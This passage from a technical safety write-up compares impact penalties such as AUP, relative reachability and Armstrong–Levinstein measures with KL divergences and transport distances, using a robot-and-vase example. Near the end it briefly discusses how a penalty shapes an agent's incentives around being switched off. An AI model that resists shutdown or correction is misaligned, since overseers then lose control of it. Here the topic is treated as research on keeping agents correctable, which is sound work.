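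In a deterministic world, the same proof works for RR with the stepwise inaction baseline. The cost from $a$ to $b$ is the average loss in reachability after $a$ compared with $b$. This cost isn't symmetric, since breaking a vase makes some states unreachable that waiting keeps reachable, but the proof doesn't require symmetry. With the starting-state and inaction baselines, the no-op itself can have a positive penalty, so the penalty can't be rewritten as a distance that is zero between identical policies.

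### Comparing the next states

AUP's penalty can also become a distance between states of the world. This requires auxiliary rewards that depend only on the state, as in the SafeLife version by Turner and colleagues. Let $P_a$ be the distribution of the next state after action $a$, and $P_\varnothing$ its distribution after a no-op. As before, the difference in Q-values is then γ times the difference in expected optimal value, so

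$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \gamma \sum_{i=1}^N \Big| \mathbb{E}_{P_a}[V_i] - \mathbb{E}_{P_\varnothing}[V_i] \Big|.$$

An absolute value is the solution to a small maximization problem: $|x| = \max_{-1 \le w \le 1} wx$. The best weight is 1 if $x$ is positive and −1 if it is negative. Each auxiliary goal can have its own weight, so the sum of the maxima is the maximum of the sum:

$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \gamma \max_{w \in [-1,1]^N} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{P_a}[g_w] - \mathbb{E}_{P_\varnothing}[g_w] \Big), \qquad g_w = \sum_{i=1}^N w_i V_i.$$

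For example, if an action raises one expected value by 3 and lowers another by 2, the best weights are 1 and −1, and the maximum is 5.

The expression after γ is an integral probability metric. Agrawal and Horel (2020), in *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics*, interpret such a metric as the largest difference in expectation between two random outcomes when both are observed through the same function from a chosen set. Here the set contains every combination of the auxiliary optimal values with weights between −1 and 1. Dividing by SCALE rescales the result by the same factor for every action in a given state.

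The set of functions determines what counts as a large change. If we replaced the optimal values with one indicator function per state, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, the sum would be $\sum_x |P_a(x) - P_\varnothing(x)|$, which is twice the total variation distance. In a deterministic world, this would equal 2 for every action that leads to a different state than waiting does, so a step to the left would count as much as breaking a vase. Optimal values avoid this because an agent that has stepped to the left can still attain nearly everything it could before.

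SafeLife is at the other extreme, with one auxiliary function for billions of states. Turner and colleagues trained a neural network on frames from random exploration to compress the agent's observations into a single number, which they used as the auxiliary reward. A cruder function can also work, but not reliably. When they used a random projection instead, the agent did no better on side effects in one task than an agent without a penalty, but in the task where new cells appear at random, the projection removed 48% of the side effects.

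Because the metric compares averages, it can be zero for a gamble whose gains and losses cancel. The formula also applies to only one action at a time. Suppose a policy chooses with equal probability between an action that raises an expected value by 3 and one that lowers it by 3. Ignoring γ and SCALE, AUP's expected penalty is 3. But the next state's distribution under the whole policy has the same average value as after waiting, so the metric between that distribution and $P_\varnothing$ is zero. AUP's expected penalty averages the distances for each action, and this can exceed the distance between the policy's overall distribution and $P_\varnothing$. The transport distance between actions doesn't have this problem.

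For RR in a deterministic world, the corresponding identity is $\max(x,0) = \max_{0 \le w \le 1} wx$. The weights now run from 0 to 1, so the set of functions doesn't contain the negative of each of its members. RR is therefore a one-sided version of an integral probability metric, and swapping the two states can change its value.

### Impact measures began as distances between distributions

The first measures of impact already had this form. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) considers an AI that maximizes $u - \mu R$, where $u$ is its goal, $R$ a penalty for impact, and $\mu$ a weight. The baseline is a world in which the AI is never switched on. To give that world a definite probability, Armstrong and Levinstein imagine the switch-on signal travelling through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. If $X$ is the event that the signal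 arrives, the AI's impact is the difference between the distributions of future worlds given $X$ and given not-$X$.

Any action rearranges atoms, so the exact states of these worlds will always differ. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore describe each world $w$ by a vector $V_w$ of millions or billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and treat worlds with the same vector as equivalent. Their first measure is the largest change in the probability of any such vector:

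$$R = \max_w \big| P(V_w|X) - P(V_w|\neg X) \big|.$$

This is an integral probability metric whose functions are the indicators of single vectors. Armstrong and Levinstein remark that "softer" versions might also work, and one might be necessary. Suppose that without the AI the world is equally likely to end up with any of 1,000 vectors, and with the AI it is equally likely to end up with any of 1,000 different ones. No single probability changes by more than 0.001, so $R = 0.001$, even though the two sets of vectors don't overlap and the total variation distance between the distributions is 1. With billions of variables, the probability will normally be spread over far more than 1,000 vectors.

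Their second measure uses a large set $\mathcal{U}$ of utility functions, intended to include more or less everything that people may care about:

$$R = \max_{u \in \mathcal{U},\, \mathcal{S} \subset \mathcal{F}} \big| \mathbb{E}(u|\mathcal{S}, X) - \mathbb{E}(u|\mathcal{S}, \neg X) \big|.$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is a set of other facts about the world, and $\mathcal{S}$ is any selection from it. For a fixed selection, this is an integral probability metric with $\mathcal{U}$ as its set of functions. Naiff and Goel replace $X$ with an action and not-$X$ with the no-op, which brings the measure close to AUP.

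AUP still differs from Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty in two ways. AUP's functions are optimal values, so they measure what the agent could achieve rather than how good the outcome is. AUP also adds up the changes, while Armstrong and Levinstein take the largest. The shortcut in the four-action example lowers the two auxiliary values by 6 and 2, so the sum is 8 and the maximum is 6. Under the maximum, an agent that has already reduced one value by 6 can reduce the other by up to 6 without increasing its penalty. Unreachability has a similar fault, since breaking more vases after the first doesn't increase the penalty.

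In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) score side effects by the earth mover's distance, an optimal transport distance, between what happens with the agent and without it. They run the board without the agent for the length of an episode and then sample the next 1,000 states. They do the same after an episode with the agent. They average each sample to get the density of each type of cell at each square. The score measures how much density must be moved, and how far, to turn one average into the other.

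Moving a cell by $d$ squares counts as $\tanh(d/5)$, which is about 0.20 for one square and 0.76 for five, and approaches 1 for long distances. Each surplus or missing cell counts as 1. The safety score includes only green cells, which have no effect on the agent's reward.

Wainwright and Eckersley reserve this score for testing, because an agent trained on it would overfit to the test. Turner and colleagues therefore used two transport distances from inaction, one between actions for training and one between boards for scoring. Doing well on one doesn't guarantee doing well on the other. In two tasks without random new cells, an agent penalized for the number of cells that differed from the starting state caused fewer side effects than an AUP agent. Turner and colleagues attribute this to the penalty correlating strongly with the score on static boards. When new cells appeared at random,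 the agent with this penalty usually earned no reward.

### KL and other f-divergences from a certain no-op

An f-divergence depends on the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. A certain no-op gives every other action a probability of zero, so these ratios have a zero denominator. Agrawal and Horel use a general definition that covers this case. It multiplies the probability that the reference policy excludes by

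$$f'(\infty) = \lim_{x \to \infty} \frac{f(x)}{x},$$

the slope of $f$ at very large ratios. Let $p = \pi(\varnothing|s)$ be the probability that the agent does nothing. The ratio for ∅ is $p/1$, and the remaining probability is $1-p$, so

$$D_f(\pi \,\|\, \delta_\varnothing) = f(p) + (1-p)\, f'(\infty).$$

This formula depends on the policy only through $p$. Always taking the detour and always taking the shortcut both have $p = 0$, so every f-divergence from a baseline that always takes the no-op gives them the same penalty. But AUP's scaled penalty is 0.05 for the detour and 0.40 for the shortcut.

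The table applies the formula to the four divergences introduced earlier and to the squared Hellinger distance, for which $f(x) = (\sqrt{x}-1)^2$.

| Divergence | $f'(\infty)$ | Distance from a certain no-op | At $p = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | ∞ | ∞ unless $p = 1$ | ∞ |
| Forward KL | 0 | $-\ln p$ | 0.693 |
| Total variation | ½ | $1-p$ | 0.5 |
| Chi-squared | ∞ | ∞ unless $p = 1$ | ∞ |
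| Squared Hellinger | 1 | $2 - 2\sqrt{p}$ | 0.586 |

Under the reverse KL, any chance of acting has an infinite penalty, so the robot never moves at any positive β. Armstrong and Levinstein rejected KL for the same reason. In their setup, worlds where the signal is blocked have probability zero given that it arrives, so the divergence between the two distributions is infinite. They suggested bounded alternatives but didn't settle on one. A designer can avoid the infinite penalty by using a reference policy that sometimes acts, but then the baseline is no longer always doing nothing.

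The finite divergences have a different problem. In a single decision, fixing $p$ also fixes the divergence, so the agent does best by giving all the remaining probability to the action with the highest task reward. For any $f$ and β, the robot can therefore ignore the detour and choose only between waiting and the shortcut without doing worse.

With the forward KL, for example, the robot maximizes $(1-p) \times 1 + \beta \ln p$. The derivative is $-1 + \beta/p$, which is zero at $p = \beta$. At β = 0.25, the robot waits a quarter of the time and breaks the vase the rest of the time. Raising β makes it act less often, but it still breaks the vase whenever it acts.

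The same formula settles when AUP is an f-divergence from a certain no-op. Suppose some f-divergence, times a constant, equals AUP's expected penalty for every policy. Always taking action $a$ and always taking action $b$ have the same divergence, so $a$ and $b$ must have the same penalty. All actions other than the no-op therefore share a single scaled penalty $k$, and the expected penalty is

$$\sum_{a \neq \varnothing} \pi(a|s)\, k = k\,(1-p),$$

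which is $k$ times the total variation distance. Conversely, if all these actions do have the same penalty, AUP is a multiple of total variation. It then amounts to a flat fine for doing anything at all.

None of this rules out an f-divergence between future worlds. Armstrong and Levinstein also propose measuring impact by how easily an ideal observer could later detect that the AI had been on. The observer receives a random fraction of the data about the world at some future time. The measure is the smallest fraction at which the expected ratio between the data's probabilities with and without the AI exceeds 10 in either direction. A smaller fraction means a larger impact, so a designer would have to reverse the sign to use it as a penalty.

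This is closely related to the chi-squared divergence. Let $P$ be the distribution of the data with the AI and $Q$ the distribution without it. If the average is over futures in which the AI is on, the expected ratio is

$$\sum_x P(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} = 1 + \sum_x Q(x)\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} - 1\right)^2,$$

or one plus the chi-squared divergence, so a ratio of 10 corresponds to a divergence of 9. Because the comparison is between outcomes, a broken vase and an intact one can produce different penalties. But a harmless trace can be as easy to detect as a harmful one, and the ratio doesn't distinguish between them.

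### Where the two families of distance meet

The mismatch between transport distances and f-divergences extends beyond the no-op baseline. In *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*, Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009) proved that total variation is the only non-trivial distance, up to a constant factor, that is both an f-divergence and an integral probability metric.

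Their proof starts from the fact that every integral probability metric is a *pseudometric*. It is zero between identical distributions, it is symmetric, and it obeys the triangle inequality, so going through a third distribution is never shorter than going directly. The next step is to find every f-divergence with these properties. They show that $f$ must consist of two straight lines that meet at 1:

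$$f(x) = \begin{cases} m_1 (x-1) & \text{for } x \le 1, \\ m_2 (x-1) & \text{for } x \ge 1, \end{cases} \qquad m_1 \le m_2.$$

For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over finitely many outcomes, substituting this into the definition gives

$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{m_2 - m_1}{2} \sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|,$$

a multiple of total variation. If the slopes are equal, the divergence is zero for every pair of distributions, which is one of the trivial cases. The other is a distance that is infinite between any two distributions that differ at all.

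KL is not a distance because it isn't symmetric. At the fork, it was 0.368 nats in one direction and 0.511 nats in the other. The squared Hellinger distance is symmetric but violates the triangle inequality. It is 2 between always waiting and always taking the shortcut, but going through a policy that does each half the time takes two steps of 0.586, for a total of 1.17.

The theorem bears on AUP because AUP's transport distance is an integral probability metric. Sriperumbudur and colleagues cite the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem, which shows that a transport distance is an integral probability metric when its cost is a metric. The functions it uses are those whose values at any two points differ by no more than the cost of moving between them. AUP's cost between actions has the required symmetry and satisfies the triangle inequality.

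We need both the overlap theorem and the calculation with $p$, because the theorem concerns distances that agree for *every* pair of distributions, while AUP has one fixed reference policy. Two distances could disagree in general and still agree whenever the second distribution is $\delta_\varnothing$, and the calculation rules this out.

Whether the distance is finite depends on the definition of f-divergence. Sriperumbudur and colleagues define every f-divergence as infinite when the first distribution includes outcomes that the second excludes. Under that definition, even total variation from a baseline that always takes the no-op would be infinite for an agent that sometimes acts. Their formula for total variation instead follows the more general convention of Agrawal and Horel, which gives a distance of $1-p$.

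A transport distance accounts for how far apart outcomes are. Sriperumbudur and colleagues consider this most useful when two distributions have no outcomes in common. A policy that always acts and one that always does nothing have no outcomes in common.

### When the baseline is random

A baseline that always takes the no-op can be unsuitable. Krakovna and colleagues allow the baseline action to come from an *inaction policy*, which can choose other actions. For a car on a winding road, they suggest a policy of following the road, since doing nothing would cause a crash. An inaction policy might also choose its actions at random. Naiff and Goel point out that even if the baseline action is always the no-op, the baseline *state* is random in a stochastic world, although AUP's baseline Q-values are fixed numbers.

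There are at least three natural ways to measure distance from a random baseline. The transport distance is the lowest average cost over all ways of pairing outcomes from the two distributions. The average pairwise cost is the average cost between outcomes drawn independently from each distribution. The difference of means compares the averages of the two distributions. The table applies all three to the attainable value of a single auxiliary goal, where "10 or 0" means each with probability one half.

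| Baseline value | Agent's value | Transport distance | Average pairwise cost | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or 0 | 10 or 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 or 0 | Always 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 10 or 0 | 12 or 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Always 5 | 10 or 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

With a fixed baseline, as in the last row, the transport distance always equals the average pairwise cost because there is only one coupling, but the difference of means can be smaller because gains and losses cancel. With a random baseline, all three can differ.

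AUP combines two of these methods. It uses the difference of means for the world's randomness, because Q-values average over it, but adds up penalties separately for each action the agent might take. Armstrong and Levinstein's measure with utility functions uses the difference of means throughout.

*MICo* (2021) uses the average pairwise cost, also known as the Łukaszyk–Karmowski distance, to measure how similar two states are in reinforcement learning. According to *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), *MICo*'s main change from an earlier measure was to replace the transport distance with this cost. The drawback is that a distribution can have a positive distance from itself, as in the first row of the table. *MICo* notes that entropy-regularized transport distances have the same property, and the approximation for language models in *Semantic-aware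 Wasserstein Policy Regularization* is one of these. This may be tolerable in a measure of similarity, but an impact penalty with this property would penalize an agent for behaving exactly like the baseline.

There is a simple reason why no method keeps all the advantages of the certain no-op. AUP gives each action a fixed penalty $k(a) \ge 0$, whatever else the agent does, and an agent that copies the reference policy has an expected penalty of zero. To keep both properties with a random reference policy $\pi_0$, the designer would need

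$$\sum_a \pi_0(a|s)\, k(a) = 0.$$

No term in this sum is negative, so $k(a)$ must be zero for every action the reference policy might take. If the reference policy always takes the no-op, only the no-op must carry no penalty. If it waits half the time and takes the shortcut the other half, breaking the vase must carry no penalty either.

The average pairwise cost keeps a fixed penalty for each action but no longer guarantees that the reference policy has a penalty of zero. With that half-and-half reference policy and AUP's cost, waiting and the shortcut both have a penalty of 0.20, so the penalty doesn't influence the choice between them. The transport distance is zero for the reference policy, but it depends on the robot's action probabilities, so individual actions no longer have fixed penalties. If the robot chooses only between waiting and the shortcut, and takes the shortcut with probability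 $q$, the distance is $0.40 \times |q - 0.5|$. A robot that always waits has a penalty of 0.20 because it breaks the vase less often than the reference policy does.

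## Can a KL penalty do the same job with a different reference policy?

The KL divergence from a reference policy that always does nothing is infinite for any policy that might act, so a designer who wants to use KL has to give every action some probability in the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy for the robot in the four-action example waits with probability 0.97 and takes each of the other three actions with probability 0.01. The divergence is then finite, but when the robot acts, it is still more likely to take the shortcut than the detour, whatever the weight on the KL penalty.

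To see why, put the reward and the penalty under one logarithm:

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\, r(a) - \beta \sum_a \pi(a) \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} = -\beta \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta}}.$$

The right-hand side would be a KL divergence if the denominators added up to 1. Let $Z_r$ be their sum, and let $\pi^*(a) = \pi_0(a)\, e^{r(a)/\beta} / Z_r$. Then the objective equals

$$\beta \ln Z_r - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

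The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, the reference policy with each probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results rescaled to add up to 1. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof for language models. In the example, the best policy makes the shortcut $e^{0.20/\beta}$ times as likely as the detour, so the shortcut is more likely at every β.

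| β | Wait | Detour | Carry the vase | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.930 | 0.021 | 0.022 | 0.026 |
| 0.2 | 0.262 | 0.148 | 0.189 | 0.401 |
| 0.05 | 0.000 | 0.017 | 0.047 | 0.936 |

With an impact penalty, the agent picks the detour at any λ between 4/7 and 16. The lower limit is 0.20/0.35, the shortcut's extra reward divided by its extra impact, and the upper limit is 0.80/0.05, the detour's reward divided by its impact. With a KL penalty, no β makes the agent favor the detour if the reference policy gives the detour and the shortcut equal probability. The reference policy would already have to make the detour more likely than the shortcut by a factor of more than $e^{0.20/\beta}$.

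### Moving the impact penalty into the reference policy

The impact penalty itself supplies such a reference policy. Suppose the agent has both penalties, an impact penalty with weight λ and a KL penalty with weight τ. Write $d(a)$ for the impact of action $a$, which in the example is AUP's scaled penalty. The same step as before, with $-\lambda d$ in place of the reward, gives

$$-\lambda \sum_a \pi(a)\, d(a) - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = -\tau \sum_a \pi(a) \ln \frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)\, e^{-\lambda d(a)/\tau}}.$$

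Now rescale the denominators to add up to 1:

$$\tilde\pi_0(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\, e^{-\lambda d(a)/\tau}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_a \pi_0(a)\, e^{-\lambda d(a)/\tau}.$$

The two penalties together then equal a single KL penalty and a constant:

$$-\lambda\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[d] - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = -\tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tilde\pi_0) + \tau \ln Z.$$

This holds for every policy, not just the best one. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves the general form of the identity, which allows any bounded reward in the exponent.

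We can check this in the example with τ = 0.2 and λ = 1. The original reference policy gives the detour and the shortcut equal probability. The tilt multiplies the odds of the detour over the shortcut by $e^{0.35/0.2} = e^{1.75}$, and the task reward divides them by $e^{0.20/0.2} = e^{1}$. The detour is therefore $e^{0.75}$, or about 2.1, times as likely as the shortcut.

| | Wait | Detour | Carry the vase | Shortcut |
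|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact $d$ | 0 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Multiplier $e^{-\lambda d/\tau}$ | 1 | 0.779 | 0.223 | 0.135 |
| Tilted reference policy | 0.988 | 0.0079 | 0.0023 | 0.0014 |
| Best policy, original reference | 0.262 | 0.148 | 0.189 | 0.401 |
| Best policy, tilted reference | 0.553 | 0.243 | 0.089 | 0.115 |

The detour overtakes the shortcut at λ = 4/7, as it does without a KL penalty, because τ divides both the reward and the impact. But the KL term makes the robot's choice probabilistic, so it still breaks the vase 11% of the time. Raising λ to 4 lowers this to 0.04%, but no finite λ brings it to zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the best policy under a KL penalty gives every action some probability if the reference policy does. This is useful in that paper, where it keeps a text generator from collapsing onto a few outputs, but it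 is a drawback when a robot needs to avoid breaking a vase.

The same paper shows that a KL penalty towards a uniform reference policy equals an entropy bonus (a reward for acting randomly) up to a constant. An impact penalty combined with an entropy bonus can therefore also be written exactly as a KL penalty. At the same settings, the reference policy for that KL penalty waits with probability 0.47, takes the detour with 0.36, carries the vase with 0.10 and takes the shortcut with 0.06.

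Developers of language models already use this algebra with safety scores. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, 2024) consider a model that should maximize a reward subject to a minimum average safety score $g$. They prove that the best policy is the one trained on reward alone, multiplied by $e^{\lambda g/\beta}$ and rescaled, where λ is the multiplier on the safety constraint. A developer can therefore train for reward first, then train the resulting policy for safety with a KL weight of β/λ. The stages can also be reversed, and if $g = -d$, training for safety first produces the tilted reference policy. In their experiments, the two-stage method made the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca more helpful and less harmful than Safe RLHF did, a method that trains on both goals at once.

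Wachi and colleagues note that their theorem needs the reverse KL because the proof uses $e^{x+y} = e^x e^y$. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses the same closed form to shift a reference model towards responses whose reward minus a weighted cost is high.

### With more than one state

In a single state, $\tau \ln Z$ is a constant and the designer can drop it. In a decision process it varies from state to state, and the agent influences which states it visits. As long as impact depends only on the current state and action, the full identity is

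$$\mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_t \gamma^t \big[ r - \lambda d - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_0) \big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_t \gamma^t \big[ r + \tau \ln Z(s_t) - \tau D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\tilde\pi_0) \big].$$

Impact is never negative, so $Z(s) \le 1$ and the extra term is a penalty. The penalty is largest in states where the original reference policy tends to have a large impact.

Leaving out the $\tau \ln Z$ term can remove the impact penalty altogether. Suppose the robot reaches a fork where one of the two corridors has a vase in it. In that corridor, the reference policy always walks straight on and breaks the vase, for an impact of 0.40. Tilting a probability of 1 and rescaling it gives 1 again, so the tilted reference policy also walks straight on, and the KL penalty for doing so is zero. At λ = 1, the whole impact penalty of 0.40 is in $\tau \ln Z$. Without that term, the robot at the fork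 has no reason to avoid the corridor with the vase.

The designer can get rid of the state term by using a reference policy that looks ahead. Define

$$W(s) = \tau \ln \sum_a \pi_0(a|s)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{-\lambda d(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[W(s')]}{\tau}\Big),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. This is the best total that an agent could achieve from $s$ if it had the two penalties and no task reward. Its best policy is

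$$\hat\pi_0(a|s) = \pi_0(a|s)\, \exp\!\Big(\frac{-\lambda d(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[W(s')] - W(s)}{\tau}\Big).$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging,

$$-\lambda d(s,a) + \tau \ln \pi_0(a|s) = \tau \ln \hat\pi_0(a|s) + W(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[W(s')].$$

Over a whole episode, the $W$ terms cancel except for $W(s_0)$, which the policy can't affect, because each step subtracts what the next step adds. The two penalties together are then exactly equivalent to a KL penalty towards $\hat\pi_0$, with no extra reward. In the corridor example, with γ = 0.9, τ = 0.2 and equal original probabilities at the fork, the new reference policy has probability 0.14 of entering the corridor with the vase. But to find this policy, the designer has to solve a planning problem about impact before the agent starts on its task. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* presents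 a model of planning with the same structure, based on a default policy, in which the logarithm of the normalizer becomes part of each state's value.

### How much the rewriting means

The identity makes an impact penalty a KL penalty only in a weak sense because, as with the transport distance, the proof never uses the fact that $d$ measures impact. It would even work for the task reward. The first derivation absorbed that reward into the reference policy, so the whole objective became a KL penalty towards $\pi^*$. Designers can also move the reference policy into the reward. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, assumes a uniform prior over actions and notes that this loses no generality because the reward can absorb any other prior. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), adding a multiple of the reference model's log-probability to the reward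 is equivalent to changing the reference model's temperature, which controls how sharply it favours its likeliest outputs.

The designer also has to know $d(a)$ to tilt the reference policy. For AUP, this means learning the same auxiliary Q-functions as before. A reference policy made from example answers or past behaviour contains the tilt only if whoever produced them already avoided impact in the right proportions.

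The two weights are also not interchangeable. λ shapes the reference policy through the ratio λ/τ, while τ sets how strongly the agent keeps to that policy. Suppose a team computes the tilted reference policy at λ = 1 and τ = 0.2, stores it, and later halves the KL weight to 0.1 because the robot waits too much. The stored tilt still favours the detour by a factor of $e^{1.75}$, but the reward now favours the shortcut by a factor of $e^{0.20/0.1} = e^2$, so the shortcut becomes more likely than the detour. With a fixed reference policy, the effective impact weight is the KL weight times the stored ratio λ/τ, which is 5, so halving the KL weight lowers the impact weight from 1 to 0.5, below the threshold of 4/7.

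An impact penalty with no KL or entropy term corresponds to τ = 0, where the formula breaks down because it divides by τ. As τ shrinks at λ = 1, the tilted reference policy's probability of choosing the no-op approaches 1. At τ = 0.01, the shortcut's multiplier is $e^{-40}$. The KL weight τ approaches zero while the exponent's magnitude $\lambda d/\tau$ grows, so their product stays at $\lambda d$. A pure impact penalty is therefore a limit of KL penalties but isn't one itself.

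### KL from what would happen without control

So far the KL penalty has compared probabilities of actions. In *linearly solvable control* it compares probabilities of next states, and there KL itself measures departure from inaction. Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (2006), introduced the approach, and Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, extended it. The agent doesn't pick from a list of actions. It chooses the probability $u(x'|x)$ of each next state $x'$ directly, at a cost of

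$$q(x) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(u(\cdot|x)\,\|\,p(\cdot|x)\big).$$

The state cost $q$ describes the task. The *passive dynamics* $p$ are the probabilities of the next states when "the controller does nothing" (*A Unifying Framework for Linearly Solvable Control*, 2012). The KL cost is zero only if the agent leaves these probabilities unchanged. The passive dynamics are a stepwise inaction baseline because the comparison starts from the current state at every step.

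Todorov illustrates the control cost with a coin. Heads costs 1, tails costs 0, and the coin is fair if the agent leaves it alone. Doing nothing costs 0.5 on average. Forcing tails removes that cost but adds a control cost of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats. The best choice is to bias the coin to land heads with probability 0.27, for a total cost of 0.27 + 0.11 = 0.38. In general, the best $u$ is $p$ multiplied by $e^{-v(x')}$ and rescaled, where $v$ is the lowest expected future cost. The proof uses the same regrouping under one logarithm, which also makes the equation for $e^{-v}$ linear and gives the method its name.

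As a measure of impact, the KL penalty is sensibly smaller for outcomes that were likely anyway. Making an outcome certain incurs a penalty of $\ln(1/p)$ if it would otherwise have had probability $p$. Knocking over a vase that was about to fall incurs almost no penalty, while knocking over one that had a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling incurs 6.9 nats. But forcing a door to swing shut also incurs 6.9 nats if it had a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so by itself. The penalty measures how improbable a change was, not how much it matters or whether the agent could undo it. To penalize breaking the vase more than shutting the door, the designer would have to build that difference into $q$, which requires thinking of vases in advance.

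The agent also can't produce any transition that has probability zero under the passive dynamics. *Actor-Critic for Linearly-Solvable Continuous MDP with Partially Known Dynamics* (2017) notes that a system that is deterministic without control therefore stays deterministic with it. In a room where nothing moves unless the robot acts, the robot couldn't do anything. According to Todorov, the passive dynamics in discrete problems are usually a random walk. *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) explains that in a grid the walk represents which squares the agent can reach in one move.

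But a random walk is a strange version of doing nothing. Suppose the robot's walk is equally likely to stand still or step to each of four neighbouring squares, one of which contains the vase. The KL penalty for choosing any one option with certainty is $\ln 5 \approx 1.61$ nats, so standing still is penalized as much as breaking the vase.

The size of the penalty also depends on how noisy the world is. In the continuous version, applying a control force $u$ for a short time $h$ incurs a penalty of $h\lVert u\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the amplitude of the noise. If the noise is a tenth as large, the penalty for the same force is 100 times larger. Todorov lists this coupling as a limitation that larger state costs can partly offset. He thinks a more significant limitation is that noise and control must be able to cause the same transitions.

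Todorov also shows how to fit the passive dynamics to costs that someone has already chosen. Given an ordinary MDP with a cost $\ell(x,a)$ for each action, he looks for $q$ and $p$ such that

$$q(x) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot|x,a)\,\|\,p(\cdot|x)\big) = \ell(x,a) \quad \text{for every action } a,$$

where $P(\cdot|x,a)$ is the distribution of next states after $a$. Consider the case where the cost is an impact penalty, $\ell = \lambda d$, and each action leads for certain to a different state. The KL divergence is then $-\ln p(x_a|x)$, where $x_a$ is the state that follows $a$, so $p(x_a|x)$ has to be proportional to $e^{-\lambda d(a)}$. This is the tilted reference policy again, with τ = 1 and a uniform starting point. The fitted $p$ no longer describes what happens when the agent does nothing. It is an encoding of the impact penalty, and the designer needed the penalty to compute it.

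### What each penalty insures against

Designers add both kinds of penalty partly because they don't fully trust the reward. For KL, Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, make this precise. They imagine an adversary who knows the agent's policy and subtracts an amount $\Delta r(a)$ from the reward of each action. With β as the weight on the KL penalty (they write it as 1/β), the adversary's limit in each state is

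$$\sum_a \pi_0(a)\, e^{\Delta r(a)/\beta} \le 1.$$

Under this limit, the adversary can lower some rewards only by raising others. The most damaging choice is $\Delta r(a) = \beta \ln(\pi(a)/\pi_0(a))$. It meets the limit exactly, and its average under the agent's policy is β times the KL divergence. So an agent with a KL penalty is maximizing the reward it would get in the worst case.

AUP has a worst-case reading too, which follows from the same rewriting of absolute values that turned its penalty into an integral probability metric:

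$$r(a) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{PENALTY}(a)}{\text{SCALE}} = \min_{w \in [-1,1]^N} \Big[ r(a) + \frac{\lambda}{\text{SCALE}} \sum_{i=1}^N w_i \big( Q_i(a) - Q_i(\varnothing) \big) \Big].$$

Here the adversary adds a hidden goal, which combines the auxiliary goals with any weights up to a limit, and the agent gains or loses according to how its action changes what it could attain. The shortcut lowers both auxiliary values, so the worst weights are both 1, and the loss at λ = 1 is the scaled penalty of 0.40.

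Turner and colleagues don't derive this formula, and they decline to assume that a designer could specify a reasonable set of possible reward functions for robust optimization. But the formula fits their remark that λ loosely expresses how badly the designer thinks the reward might be misspecified. It also fits the situation they have in mind, in which the designers watch the agent, correct its reward and let it continue, so what the agent could still attain under the corrected reward matters.

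The table shows the most each adversary can take from a robot that is certain to choose a given action. The KL weight is 0.2 and λ is 1.

| Action | KL, original reference | AUP | KL, tilted reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.006 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Detour | 0.921 | 0.05 | 0.967 |
| Carry the vase | 0.921 | 0.30 | 1.217 |
| Shortcut | 0.921 | 0.40 | 1.317 |

With the original reference policy, the KL penalty protects the robot equally against the detour and the shortcut turning out worse than expected, because that policy takes both equally rarely. AUP mainly protects it against having broken something a later goal would need. Tilting the reference policy adds the two losses together, apart from a constant of 0.004, which is the $\tau \ln Z$ term in the identity.

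If the penalty counts only losses, the weights run from 0 to 1, and the hidden goal is always better served when the agent can do more. Penalizing all changes also allows negative weights, which add goals that are better served when the agent can do less. An agent about to be switched off then has to allow for the possibility that its designers have such a goal, and this can lead it to leave the switch alone.

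Neither guarantee covers reward errors that its adversary cannot choose. In practice AUP can do better than its guarantee. For example, Turner and colleagues' random auxiliary goals kept the agent from pushing the box into the corner.

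## Is an impact baseline the same thing as a reference policy?

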